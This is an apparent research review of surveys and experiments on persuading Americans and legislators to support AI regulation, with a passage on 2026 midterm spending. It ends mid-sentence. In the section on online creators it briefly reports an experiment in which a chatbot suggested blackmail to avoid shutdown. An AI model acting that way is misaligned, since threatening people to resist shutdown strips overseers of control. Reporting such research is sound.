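Respondents in the Washington AI Network poll preferred "independent" scientists, and those in Walter and colleagues' survey had low trust in "AI scientists." These results suggest that academics should explain who pays them, and that a professor without industry funding may benefit from saying so. But the two surveys asked different questions, and neither tested whether the word "independent" changes how people react to a warning.

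Scientists may not be needed to reach people who have little regard for science. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and grouped them by how much authority they thought science should have. Among those who gave science the least authority, 52.9% considered AI very or extremely risky for society, compared with 44.4% of the middle group and 48.4% of those who gave it the most. Since people who doubt scientists are at least as worried about AI as others, campaigners probably don't need to convince them of the general danger and can look for a messenger who can make the case for a particular rule.

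People may believe religious leaders about AI risk. *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* describes a survey of almost 6,200 Americans by the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that opposes blocking state AI laws. Voters agreed more strongly with statements by Pope Leo XIV and the Republican senator Josh Hawley than with one by Marc Andreessen, an investor in AI companies.

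This doesn't show that the pope is a persuasive messenger, because the three men said different things. The pope said that AI must be designed for the human good, which few people would dispute whoever said it. Hawley called AI a threat, and Andreessen said that it may be one of the best things people have ever produced. Researchers could test this fairly by attributing the pope's sentence to him for one group, to a secular ethicist for another and to nobody for a third. They should then ask all three groups about a specific law, since people can agree that AI should serve humanity without committing to any policy.

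The polls offer only indirect evidence about parents and workers as messengers. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) asked Americans whom they trust to use AI responsibly. Net trust, the share who trust minus the share who don't, was +7 for family members and +5 for friends, but −14 for AI companies, −18 for large technology companies and −22 for news organisations. This suggests that people might listen to someone they know, but it may not apply to a parent they don't know who appears in an advertisement.

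Parents and workers also know different things from scientists. A mother can describe what a chatbot told her son, and a translator can describe how AI changed her job, but neither can say from experience whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Campaigns might therefore have parents and workers explain why a harm matters and have a technical expert explain the rule. A union would also know the workplace, but listeners could reasonably suspect it of putting its members' jobs first.

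### Online creators

Since 2025, several safety groups have paid or trained online creators to talk about AI. The Frame Fellowship in California supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks and required 60% of the content they made during that time to be about AI's effects on society. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month.

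Creators can reach more people than advocacy groups can on their own. The videos on ControlAI's YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One of ControlAI's paid collaborations received 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science programme SciShow that it sponsored received 1.8 million.

A video's view count doesn't show how many people it persuaded. Some viewers already agreed with its message, others stopped after a few seconds, and nobody compared viewers with similar people who hadn't seen the video. A sponsor could learn much more by advertising a video to a random half of a list of volunteers and surveying both halves a few weeks later, without mentioning the video.

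People who have watched a creator explain science for years may trust that person more than an unfamiliar campaigner. But if they notice that a safety group paid for the episode, they may suspect that the money influenced it. Hank Green, who presents SciShow, said he leans towards thinking it is "silly to think AI would kill us". His doubts might make the sponsored warning more believable, since he plainly isn't a committed campaigner, or they might persuade his viewers not to worry.

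Creators also have an incentive to exaggerate. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel on AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video drew few views until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper. It then received 10 million views. YouTube's recommendations or other factors could have caused the rise, but creators who see such results learn to choose more alarming titles. Viewers who later decide that a title misled them may be harder to convince about a real danger.

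### Politicians as party cues

A well-known politician's name acts as a party cue. Ma and Miles (2025) tested such cues in two survey experiments that randomly varied which parties supported an imaginary free-trade agreement. People became significantly less supportive when they learned that their own party opposed the agreement or that the other party supported it.

If people turn against AI rules endorsed by political figures they dislike, a campaign could lose Republicans by putting Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, on its leaflets, or Democrats by using Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. Both endorsed a shared declaration of priorities for AI policy, which included keeping humans in charge and holding AI companies accountable. The consumer campaigner Ralph Nader and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck endorsed it too. Using the names together would show each side someone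 it likes as well as someone it dislikes, but Democrats might still react more to Bannon than to Sanders. The endorsers can also agree more easily on principles than on a bill that creates a new agency.

Surveys suggest that partisans' confidence in AI depends partly on who holds power. *Support for AI Development* (2024) found that Republicans began to support AI development more than Democrats did in December 2024, the month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress. By February 2026, Democrats had also become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026).

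Democrats and Republicans have stayed closer in their support for regulation. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 adults in July and early August 2026. The parties had "switched places" in their overall confidence, yet 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation.

Researchers disagree about how partisan AI has become. *How New Issues Become Polarized* found broad bipartisan support for early AI policy among state legislators, partly because the parties hadn't yet taken positions for their members to follow. But PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* describes a study in which opinions on how to respond to AI were already lining up with party preferences. Both findings can be true if people agree that something should be done but disagree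 about whether to restrict the technology, retrain workers or pay compensation.

Trump gave Republicans a much stronger cue in September 2026, when he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. In polls published the following month by Navigator Research and Reuters/Ipsos, 61% of Republicans still wanted more or stricter regulation. His opposition evidently hadn't turned most Republicans against regulation, but the polls can't show how many would have supported it if he had said nothing.

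Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, describe an experiment that randomly varied the content and source of messages about AI and measured support for AI regulation. Their abstract gives no results.

A direct test would describe one rule, such as testing before release, and tell different respondents that Republican leaders, Democratic leaders, both or neither supported it. Researchers would have to analyse each party's supporters separately, because an endorsement that attracts one side may repel the other and leave the average unchanged. Detecting a fall in support from 60% to 55% among Republicans would take about 1,500 Republicans for each version.

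### Does a narrow set of spokespeople put people off?

Some people in the AI safety movement worry that its best-known speakers are mostly white men with technical backgrounds. They think this may lead women and others to conclude that AI risk isn't a concern for people like them.

Rethink Priorities replied that its surveys showed the opposite. Women were more likely than men to expect harm from AI, and more supportive of both regulation and a pause. Eom and colleagues similarly found that 51.0% of women and 45.1% of men considered AI very or extremely risky for society, a gap of 5.9 points with a margin of error of about 4. In Morning Consult's survey, 12% of women and 25% of men felt very positive about AI.

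This is good evidence against the claim that women have dismissed the danger because of who describes it, but it doesn't show that the choice of speaker is harmless. Women may be more worried for reasons unrelated to the safety movement, such as their experience of AI at work, and might support rules even more strongly if other women made the argument. Rethink Priorities thinks an experiment on the question would be worthwhile and fairly easy to run.

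Besides opinion, spokespeople might also affect who joins the AI safety movement and who hears its arguments. A woman can favour strict regulation and still decide not to join a group in which nobody resembles her. A survey about regulation wouldn't show this, or show who had never heard the argument. Janet Oganah, a Kenyan-born Frame fellow, posts about AI and work to an audience that is about 70% female and spread across Africa, Britain and the United States. She thinks her followers might not otherwise hear from the safety movement.

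## How does distrust of government affect support for rules?

Many Americans want the government to control AI but doubt it will do the job well. Most people in the October 2026 AP-NORC poll wanted the government to keep AI under human control, but the Los Angeles Times reports that 67% disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI.

People can also agree with arguments both for and against regulation. In summer 2025, the Program for Public Consultation (2025) at the University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 adults about regulating AI companies, after telling them that the government's role was a matter of debate. According to RCR Wireless' *UMD survey finds bipartisan support for AI regulation* (2025), 59% to 69% agreed with arguments against regulation, such as that the private sector could deal with risks faster, and 77% to 84% agreed with arguments for it. So at least 36% of respondents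 (59 + 77 − 100) agreed with arguments on both sides.

People distrust government for different reasons. Some fear that officials will restrict companies too much, while others fear that officials lack the skill to regulate AI or will do whatever the companies want. A Utah science teacher interviewed about the AP-NORC poll was frustrated that "we're not going to regulate them". She distrusts the government because it does too little, so her distrust is a reason to want rules.

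### Three possible explanations

People may distrust AI companies even more than they distrust the government. If so, they would likely choose the government over the companies when those are the only options, but prefer someone else, such as independent experts, when they can.

Alternatively, people may trust specific rules more than the agencies that would administer them. If so, a requirement such as testing before release should be more popular than "regulation", and support should fall when survey respondents are told that officials would be in charge of the testing.

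Or people may want regulation in principle, but not from the politicians now in office. Each party's voters should then trust the government more as a regulator when their own party is in power, while their support for rules stays about the same. Voters in both parties should also support a regulator that neither party controls.

### Trust and support in the 2023 AIMS survey

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed 1,099 American adults' answers to the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of May to July 2023. On a scale from 1 to 7, people trusted governments slightly less than companies (an average of 3.09 against 3.42), which counts against the idea that distrust of companies is stronger. But they were more positive about governments' power, giving an average of 4.79 to the statement that governments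 can effectively enforce rules on AI development.

The researchers then estimated how trust was related to support for slowing AI development and for banning some advanced systems, such as AI smarter than humans. For each kind of trust, the table shows the difference in support, in standard deviations, associated with one standard deviation more trust. They controlled for the other kinds of trust and for demographics.

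| More trust in | Slowing AI | Banning advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | +0.23 | +0.20 |
| AI companies | −0.27 | −0.11 |
| AI technology | −0.37 | −0.39 |

Perceived risk predicted support better than any kind of trust did. When the researchers added it to the model, its coefficients were 0.49 for slowing and 0.59 for banning, and the coefficients for trust in governments fell to 0.16 and 0.12.

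The abstract says that people with higher trust in government favour regulation. That holds only when comparing people who trust companies and AI equally. Without those controls, trust in governments had almost no correlation with support for slowing AI (−0.05) or banning it (−0.01). People who trusted governments also tended to trust companies (a correlation of 0.50), and people who trusted companies tended to oppose slowing AI (−0.41). With only these two kinds of trust in the model, the coefficient for trust in governments is:

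β = (−0.05 + 0.41 × 0.50) / (1 − 0.50²) ≈ 0.21

That is close to the 0.23 in the table. So a campaign that knows only that a voter trusts the government can infer almost nothing about whether she wants AI slowed. It can infer more if it also knows that she distrusts AI companies.

The measure of trust in governments is also broad, averaging one question about trust with two about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. When Bullock and colleagues used the trust question alone, the coefficient for slowing AI fell from 0.23 to 0.09. Believing that governments can regulate AI may therefore matter more than trusting them.

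### Why raising trust might not raise support

Bullock and colleagues say they couldn't test what causes what. Trust in governments might make people support rules. But someone who already wants AI slowed may come to believe that governments can slow it, because the alternative is to give up hope. Or a general belief in collective action could produce both the trust and the support.

Even if trust does cause support, a campaign may be unable to raise one kind of trust alone. Suppose that all the coefficients in the table were causal, and that a story about officials and an AI company working well together raised trust in both by one standard deviation. The expected change in support for slowing AI would be:

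0.23 − 0.27 = −0.04 standard deviations

The campaign would have made people more trusting and gained nothing.

An experiment could test how distrust of government affects support for rules, using the method of the study that gave an invented news outlet a good or bad reputation. Researchers could tell one group that an invented safety agency had caught dangerous products early and tell another that it had missed them, then ask both whether the agency should test AI systems. Nobody seems to have done this for AI.

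### Evidence from other countries

A German survey suggests that people's opinions of particular rules predict their support for AI regulation better than their politics do. A polling company interviewed 1,506 people aged 14 and over by telephone for the German government in June 2023, and Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analysed the answers in *Understanding support for AI regulation*. They used a Bayesian network, a statistical map of which answers help predict others.

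About 90% of people wanted legal requirements for AI. The share was 93% among those who thought the European Union's AI rules weren't strict enough, 92% among those who thought them appropriate and 73% among those who thought them too strict. The share was 94% among people who intended to vote for the left and 88% among those who intended to vote for the right.

Cremaschi and colleagues report that opinions of the EU rules explained 32.9% of the variance in support, and voting intention 13.4%. These figures look too high. The paper defines the measure as the variance in average support between groups, divided by the total variance. The total is 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09. Using the paper's own figures for the four groups (not strict enough, appropriate, too strict and don't know), the share is:

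[0.318 × 0.034² + 0.489 × 0.022² + 0.114 × 0.171² + 0.079 × 0.024²] / 0.09 ≈ 0.04

Opinions of the rules therefore explain about 4% of the variance, and a similar calculation gives about 2% for voting intention. The published percentages may be shares of the variation that the network could predict rather than of all variation. The ranking is the same either way, but neither factor is a strong predictor.

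The result is also less surprising than it sounds, because people who think rules are too strict will naturally be less keen on them. Only 23% of people had heard of the EU regulation, which wasn't yet law, and the analysis included no measure of trust in government. Its most useful finding for this question is that nearly three-quarters of those who disliked the EU's approach still wanted some kind of legal requirements.

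In April 2025, the research group AlgoSoc surveyed 6,961 people in Brazil, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and the United States for *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025). In all six countries, people generally wanted the government to decide when AI is safe and didn't want companies to develop it without restrictions. Danes usually trust their government much more than Brazilians or South Africans do, so low trust doesn't seem to stop people from wanting the government to decide. But people wanted regulation only for high-risk systems, and many were ambivalent.

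### Who should be responsible?

American polls give very different answers about whether the government or companies should be in charge of AI safety, largely because they offer different options. In Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026), an April survey of 2,840 registered voters, 43% said companies should be primarily responsible for AI safety, 28% said the government and 26% said an independent third party. Two months later, Verasight asked 1,690 adults who should have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree over safety, and 49% chose the government and 16% the companies (*Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026).

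The two samples differed, but the meaning of "responsible" probably matters more. A carmaker is responsible for building safe cars, and the government is responsible for checking that it does. In the April survey, 91% of voters wanted at least some government regulation of AI. So at least 34% (91 + 43 − 100) both wanted regulation and named companies as primarily responsible. Opponents of regulation can't fairly count the 43% as people who want to leave AI to the industry.

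Polls that split the government into parts can also make companies look more popular as overseers of AI. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a December 2025 Fox News poll in which 28% of voters wanted the tech industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The industry came first, but the three government options totaled 61%. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that when Fox News asked about each body separately in May, nearly equal shares of voters thought the industry and the federal government should have a great deal of responsibility.

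| Poll | What people chose | Companies | Government | Independent body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balara, December 2025 | One overseer | 28% | 61% in total | Not offered |
| Verasight, April 2026 | Who is primarily responsible | 43% | 28% | 26% |
| Balara, May 2026 | Each body separately | 54% | Federal 51%, states 39% | Not reported |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Who has the final say | 16% | 49% | Not offered |
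| Navigator Research, October 2026 | The three most trusted to regulate | 21% | New federal agency 33% | 48% |

In a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll reported in MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. An agency is a particular kind of regulator, and people can take "bipartisan" as assurance that the other party won't control it, so the result doesn't show that support for the government rose from 28% in April. Offering half the sample "a government agency" and the other half "a bipartisan government agency" would test the effect of the word "bipartisan".

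Many people may not trust any of the available choices to manage the most capable AI systems. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, surveyed 2,000 adults in March and April 2025 through a panel run by the research organisation RAND. On a ten-point scale, 78% rated the importance of monitoring these systems at 6 or more. But when the researchers asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" them, the most common answer was "none of the above". The most popular named options were partnerships between governments and companies and partnerships between several countries.

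Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as a sign that people had no opinion, but it could equally mean that they had considered every option and trusted none. In addition, the question was about operating AI, and someone might want the government to inspect powerful systems but not run them. In Navigator's poll, which was about regulating AI, only 17% trusted none of the bodies listed.

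### Companies, agencies or politicians?

The polls give some support to the idea that people distrust companies more than they distrust the government. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 82% of voters in a survey for the AI Policy Institute said they didn't trust tech executives to regulate AI. In Verasight's June survey, 43% thought the regulations AI companies had proposed were mainly to benefit the companies, and only 9% thought they were mainly to protect the public. More people also chose the government than the companies when they had to pick between them, and independent experts ranked above both in Navigator's poll, as this explanation predicts. The AIMS averages are the main evidence against it.

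The case for specific rules over agencies is weaker than it first appears. Voice of the People's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that 81% of people favoured requiring AI programs to pass tests by the government or an independent third party before release. It also cites a poll in which 58% agreed that the government should "strictly" regulate AI, 17% disagreed, and about a quarter took no side. Among those who took a side, 77% (58 / 75) wanted strict regulation, close to the share who favoured the tests.

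In an AI Policy Institute survey, a bill requiring companies to run safety tests had 12 points more support than testing by government experts. This result makes more sense if people like requiring companies to test but are wary of giving officials a new role. If they simply trusted companies less than the government, they should have preferred government testing. However, the government tests covered only national security risks, which may also have affected the answers.

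The evidence is clearer that people's confidence in a regulator depends on who is in office. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans whether Kamala Harris, Trump's Democratic opponent in 2024, would have done better than him on AI regulation. Among Democrats, 73% said yes, compared with 8% of Republicans. This 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight issues covered, but much larger than the 24-point gap in the same survey on whether the government had done too little to regulate AI. Consistent with this, Pew found that Democrats have become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI.

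Support for the rules themselves may have shifted slightly too. The 81% who favoured tests before release included 76% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats. These figures probably come from the Maryland programme's spring 2024 survey, when a Democrat was president. In its 2025 survey, with Trump in office, 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats supported a similar plan for government certification. The 2024 survey sampled registered voters and the 2025 one sampled all adults, so the change could have other causes. But overall support barely moved, as we would expect if people mainly distrust the other party's officials.

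### What to say to people who distrust government

Instead of asking for "more regulation", campaigners have considered asking for a specific duty, an independent tester or a state law. Polls have measured support for all three, but none of the experiments described so far has tested whether any of them persuades people who distrust the government.

In Engagious' focus groups, conservatives who disliked bureaucracy preferred specific measures, which is part of the case for naming a specific duty. In the Maryland survey, 78% still supported government audits of AI systems already in use, with companies required to fix any problems, after hearing objections. But no comparable group in the survey was asked about "more regulation" in general.

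Independent testing has the most support. In Verasight's June survey, 89% supported requiring independent review of the most powerful systems before release (91% of Democrats and 87% of Republicans), while 80% would let the federal government block a risky system. The two proposals are so different that the 9-point gap may be unrelated to who is in charge.

An independent tester can't replace the government entirely. Someone has to choose the testers, decide who pays them and block the release of any system that fails. If AI companies choose and pay the testers, people who distrust the companies' proposals may distrust the tests too. A message that mentions only the tester could lose support once an opponent points out that a federal agency would enforce the results.

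There is less reason to think that a state law would reassure people. States were only 2 points ahead of Congress in the December Fox News poll and 12 points behind the federal government in May. In a 2025 survey paid for by TechNet, an industry group, most voters preferred a national framework to state-led regulation. But few people want to stop states from acting. The AI Policy Institute found that even among Republicans, only 20% supported barring state AI laws. A state law may therefore be easier to defend as a stopgap while Congress does nothing, which is how Engagious presents it.

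None of these addresses the doubt, raised by some liberals in the focus groups, that companies would flout the rules or the government would enforce them badly. Someone with that worry could still doubt that a specific duty would be followed or enforced. A message could explain who would check that companies had run the tests, what would happen if they hadn't, and who could stop a release. The AIMS survey suggests that in 2023 people generally thought governments had the power to enforce rules, so the message may need to persuade them that officials would use that power.

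Stronger enforcement could put off conservatives who fear bureaucracy. To find out, researchers could describe the same testing rule to everyone but vary who runs the tests and whether the message mentions inspections and fines. They should ask beforehand how much people trust the government and why they distrust it, to distinguish people who fear too much regulation from those who expect too little. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support from 65% to 70% within one of these groups, they would need about 1,400 of its members to see each version.

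## Do the effects last, survive opposition and lead to political action?

In nearly all the AI experiments described so far, people gave their opinions minutes after reading one message and saw no opposing arguments. A campaign for a law can take years, and its opponents will respond. It also needs people to act, for example by voting or calling a legislator. Research on other issues suggests that the effect of a single message soon fades and that competing messages weaken it. The best evidence on action about AI comes from an experiment on state legislators, which measured their interest but not their support.

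### How quickly effects fade

Battiston and colleagues ran the only one of those AI experiments with a follow-up. Their pessimistic speech raised demand for government intervention by 6.7 points, but they found no remaining effect about two months later. They could have missed a small effect, because some people drop out between surveys and leave a smaller sample.

It also doesn't show when the effect disappeared. If an effect of E₀ halves every h weeks, the amount left after t weeks is:

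E(t) = E₀ × (1/2)^(t/h)

If a 6.7-point effect had a half-life of two weeks (an invented figure), it would fall to 3.4 points after two weeks, 1.7 after four and 0.4 after eight. If the half-life were one day, almost nothing would be left after a week. A survey at two months would probably find no effect in either case, but with the two-week half-life, a campaign would have had several weeks to use the added support.

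In *Dynamic Public Opinion*, Chong and Druckman (2010) gave people competing messages about an American anti-terrorism law and a plan to limit urban growth. When days or weeks separated the messages, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the first had faded. But people who thought carefully about what they read had more stable opinions and gave more weight to the earlier message.

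For most voters, then, a warning about AI will have more effect shortly before a decision than months earlier, and so will the industry's reply. Campaigners could repeat a message to prolong its effect, but in an experiment with 1,324 participants on another subject, repeating a frame didn't consistently make it more persuasive.

### When opponents reply

Other experiments, on urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally, varied which frames people heard and how often. The quality of a frame mattered more than the number of times people heard it. Competing frames changed each other's effects but didn't eliminate them.

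The closest test of whether these effects survive opposition on AI is Battiston and colleagues' balanced speech, which had more than half the effect of the pessimistic speech. Real opponents would be a harder test, because they would dispute the warning and attack the proposed rule.

Support for AI rules also holds up in polls that include objections. Most voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey backed safety tests after reading that critics thought the tests could slow American AI. But those respondents read each objection only once, in a pollster's words. No published experiment seems to have tested a safety message against the industry's main arguments and measured support for a specific rule.

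Opponents argue that rules would slow American companies and let China take the lead. After the November 2026 midterm elections, the Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes said that "beat China" hadn't resonated where it needed to (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). That was one lobbyist's impression after her party's defeat, and nobody had tested the slogan against an alternative. The argument is probably stronger against a pause, which could stop American companies while Chinese ones continued, than against a test that takes a few weeks.

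**Lost cures and growth.** In September 2025, Gallup found that 80% of Americans wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly (reported in Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). But "more slowly" is vague, and people might answer differently if the question mentioned a delayed cancer drug.

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether hopeful messages reduce demand for government action. Among Americans, Battiston and colleagues' optimistic speech reduced it, but the mock article about AI's benefits didn't. In the dial tests, participants disbelieved much of a weak techno-optimist script.

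Leading the Future, an industry-backed network of political committees, supports candidates who oppose a "patchwork" of state AI rules, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026). In its announcement, Leading the Future (2025) called for one national framework that would create jobs and protect families. Voters can accept this argument and still support regulation, because it only disputes who should regulate.

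Whether the effects survive opposition may be the hardest of the three questions to answer. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, half of voters would let states make their own rules only until Congress acts. Opponents could win these voters over with a weak federal law that replaced stronger state ones. To test this, researchers could describe a state law to three groups. The first group would hear only the description. The second would also hear the argument that a single federal law is better than a patchwork of state laws. The third would hear that argument and learn that the federal law would require less than the state law. If support for the state law were lower in the second group than in the first, but not in the third, then pointing out that the federal law is weaker would be a good reply to the patchwork argument.

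### The experiment on state legislators

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested messages about AI on politicians. In late 2021, they worked with an AI think tank to send one of six emails, chosen at random, to each of more than 7,300 American state legislative offices. They had registered the study in advance.

Each email was framed around either technological competition or ethics. Within each frame, some emails told a story, some gave expert information with a fact sheet, and the control emails only described the think tank and linked to its website. The story subjects included growing competition between the United States and China, and the arrest of an innocent man, Robert Williams, because of facial recognition (Schiff and Schiff, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024).

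The researchers recorded whether anyone clicked on the story or fact sheet, and whether anyone registered for or attended a webinar for legislators that December. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. They concluded that stories were as effective as expert information. This surprised them because many people assume that politicians need technical expertise on a subject like AI.

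These are relative increases. If 5% of the control offices had engaged (an invented figure), the shares would have been 6.4% for expert information and 6.7% for stories. With about 2,430 offices receiving each type of content, the margin of error on the difference between those two would be:

1.96 × √(0.064 × 0.936 / 2,430 + 0.067 × 0.933 / 2,430) ≈ 0.014, or 1.4 points

In this example, the study could have missed a real one-point advantage for either approach, so "just as effective" means only that the researchers didn't detect a difference.

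The ethics frame drew as much engagement as the competition frame, regardless of party. That is encouraging for advocates who have been told that politicians only care about beating China. Offices in more professional legislatures, which tend to have more staff and longer sessions, engaged more. So did offices in states with less experience of AI legislation. Schiff and Schiff point out that the legislatures with the fewest resources probably need the information most but engaged least.

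### From a click to a vote

A click shows that someone in the legislator's office, possibly an assistant, was curious enough to open a link. It doesn't show agreement, because even a legislator who opposed all AI regulation had good reason to read what its supporters were sending. Attending a webinar takes more effort, but it still doesn't show what the legislator thought of any bill.

The control emails also contained very little about AI, so it isn't surprising that they drew less interest. The stories were about competition and facial recognition, so the experiment can't show how legislators would respond to a story about AI escaping human control. Legislators have also heard much more about AI since 2021, and their party affiliation may now matter more. *How New Issues Become Polarized* examines debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois to identify what could make the subject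 partisan.

Experiments on other subjects suggest what to try next. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five randomised trials of emails to legislators about substance use. In the first two, legislators were more likely to open a fact sheet when the sender told a personal story, either about their own substance use or why they studied it. An AI researcher who explained why she left her company might have a similar advantage, though these results only show an effect on clicks.

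Adam Zelizer tested whether briefings changed legislators' positions on real bills, an outcome closer to votes. According to Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, he prepared briefings on 16 bills while working for a caucus in a Southern state legislature. He met about 75 legislators and briefed each on four of the bills, chosen at random. The centre presents his findings as good news about lawmakers' use of expertise. Other researchers found that phone calls from an interest group's staff didn't make state legislators more likely to support its bill, though there was some evidence that calls from constituents did.

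A safety group could use Zelizer's design with several AI bills. It would need a legislature's cooperation, and it would have to brief legislators on only some of the bills it cared about.

### Getting the public to act

A warning that changes opinions may not lead to action, as the petitions in Battiston and colleagues' experiment showed. People may also need to believe that their action would achieve something. Page, Ruebeck and Walsh (2023), in *The narrative of policy change*, tested this with about 6,000 people, using the Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 American law that funds clean energy. Learning about the law raised people's belief that the government responds to citizens by only 0.07 standard deviations and didn't affect their climate advocacy. Watching a short fictional story about campaigners, whose outcome was loosely based on the law, raised the same belief by 0.5 standard deviations.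 It also increased donations to lobbying organisations by 19% and the number of people who looked for information about climate marches by 54%.

Looking up a march is much easier than going on one. Climate campaigners also had a major law to cite. AI campaigners have fewer successes, but they could test a story about how citizens helped pass a state AI law. If Page and colleagues are right, such a story could persuade more people to call their representatives than another warning would.

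### How much advertisements change votes

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 survey experiments with 34,000 people. On average, an advertisement changed a candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The average effect on vote choice was 0.7 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. The effects were similarly small for attack and positive advertisements, for both parties, and in both the primaries and the general election.

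These people watched the advertisements as part of a survey and answered questions soon afterwards. At home, many would have looked away, and any effect could have faded by election day. But most Americans already had firm opinions of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and advertisements may have more effect when voters know little about a candidate, as in many primaries for the House of Representatives.

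An effect of 0.7 points could decide a very close race, but a campaign could hardly ever measure it. In an evenly divided electorate, a field experiment with an 80% chance of detecting it would need this many people in each group:

n = 7.84 × 2 × 0.25 / 0.007² = 80,000

### What the committees spent in 2026

Two networks of political committees, both partly funded by AI companies or people who run them, fought over AI regulation in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future wants light national rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that the network had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The rival network, Public First (not the British polling company of that name), supports stricter regulation. Its organisation Public First Action had raised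 $80 million, half of it from the AI company Anthropic.

The spending and results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| Network | Spending | Candidates elected |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called |
| Public First | Over $63 million, by its own count | 10 of 17 |

Most of the money went to primaries. An analysis by The Intercept, published five days before the election, found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries and that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races (cited in HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*). According to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, Leading the Future thought primaries were a better place to build candidates' name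 recognition and shape their approach to AI policy.

### What the advertisements said

Some of the industry's advertisements avoided the subject of AI. Leading the Future's first advertisement in Texas supported Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for the House. Gold reports that it called him a "Trump conservative" and mentioned American technology investment and the race with China, but not AI directly. The Texas Tribune (2026) found other industry-funded advertisements in the state that didn't mention AI.

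In New York, a Leading the Future affiliate attacked Alex Bores, a Democrat who had written the state's AI safety law. Wright reported for CNN that one advertisement linked him to immigration raids because he had once worked for Palantir, a technology company that supplies the immigration authorities. Joe Lonsdale, one of the network's backers, had co-founded Palantir. The advertisement gave Democrats a reason to reject Bores without arguing against AI safety, which many of them supported.

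Candidates who did criticise the industry mostly talked about data centres. NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) reports that from January to August, advertisers spent over $45 million on advertisements mentioning data centres in races for governor, the House and the Senate. Republicans benefited from just over $22 million of this and Democrats from just over $21 million. Both parties largely argued that data centres get too many tax breaks, raise electricity bills and need tighter control.

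Pew Research Center's *On Facebook and Instagram, Political Ads Are Increasingly Critical of Data Centers* (2026) used an AI model to classify 20,751 political advertisements that mentioned data centres. Between January and October, the share supporting data centres fell from 42% to 3%, while the share criticising them rose from 31% to 57%. From late July, 30% of the advertisements mentioned large corporations, 24% energy use, 17% the environment and 15% water.

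The change shows what campaigners and advocacy groups thought would work. Some had probably tested their advertisements, while others may have copied rivals or followed the polls. The change isn't evidence that the advertisements affected votes, let alone opinions on AI safety rules.

### Did AI decide any races?

Critics of the AI industry could easily point to the defeat of Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Committees linked to the industry spent more than $4 million on her campaign, but she lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Truthdig's *AI’s No-Good, Very Bad Election* reports that her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline".

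But Democrats did well across the country, and Miller and colleagues describe national conditions as strongly unfavourable to Republicans, so Graham might have lost even if nobody had mentioned data centres. Comparing her result with those of similar Republicans who had no industry support would remove much of the effect of the national swing, but the candidates would still differ in their opponents, local issues and ability. The committees may also have spent so much on Graham because she was already in trouble, in which case the money would be linked to losing without having caused it.

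For a similar reason, the networks' success rates don't show that voters preferred the industry's message. Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of the time and Public First's won 59%, but Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites a WIRED report that Leading the Future gave most of its money to likely winners and that most of its candidates in competitive races lost. A committee that backed 40 certain winners and won only one of eight close races would also have an 85% success rate (41 of 48).

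Public First's record is too short to reveal much either. Even if it had picked its 17 candidates at random, the margin of error on its success rate would be:

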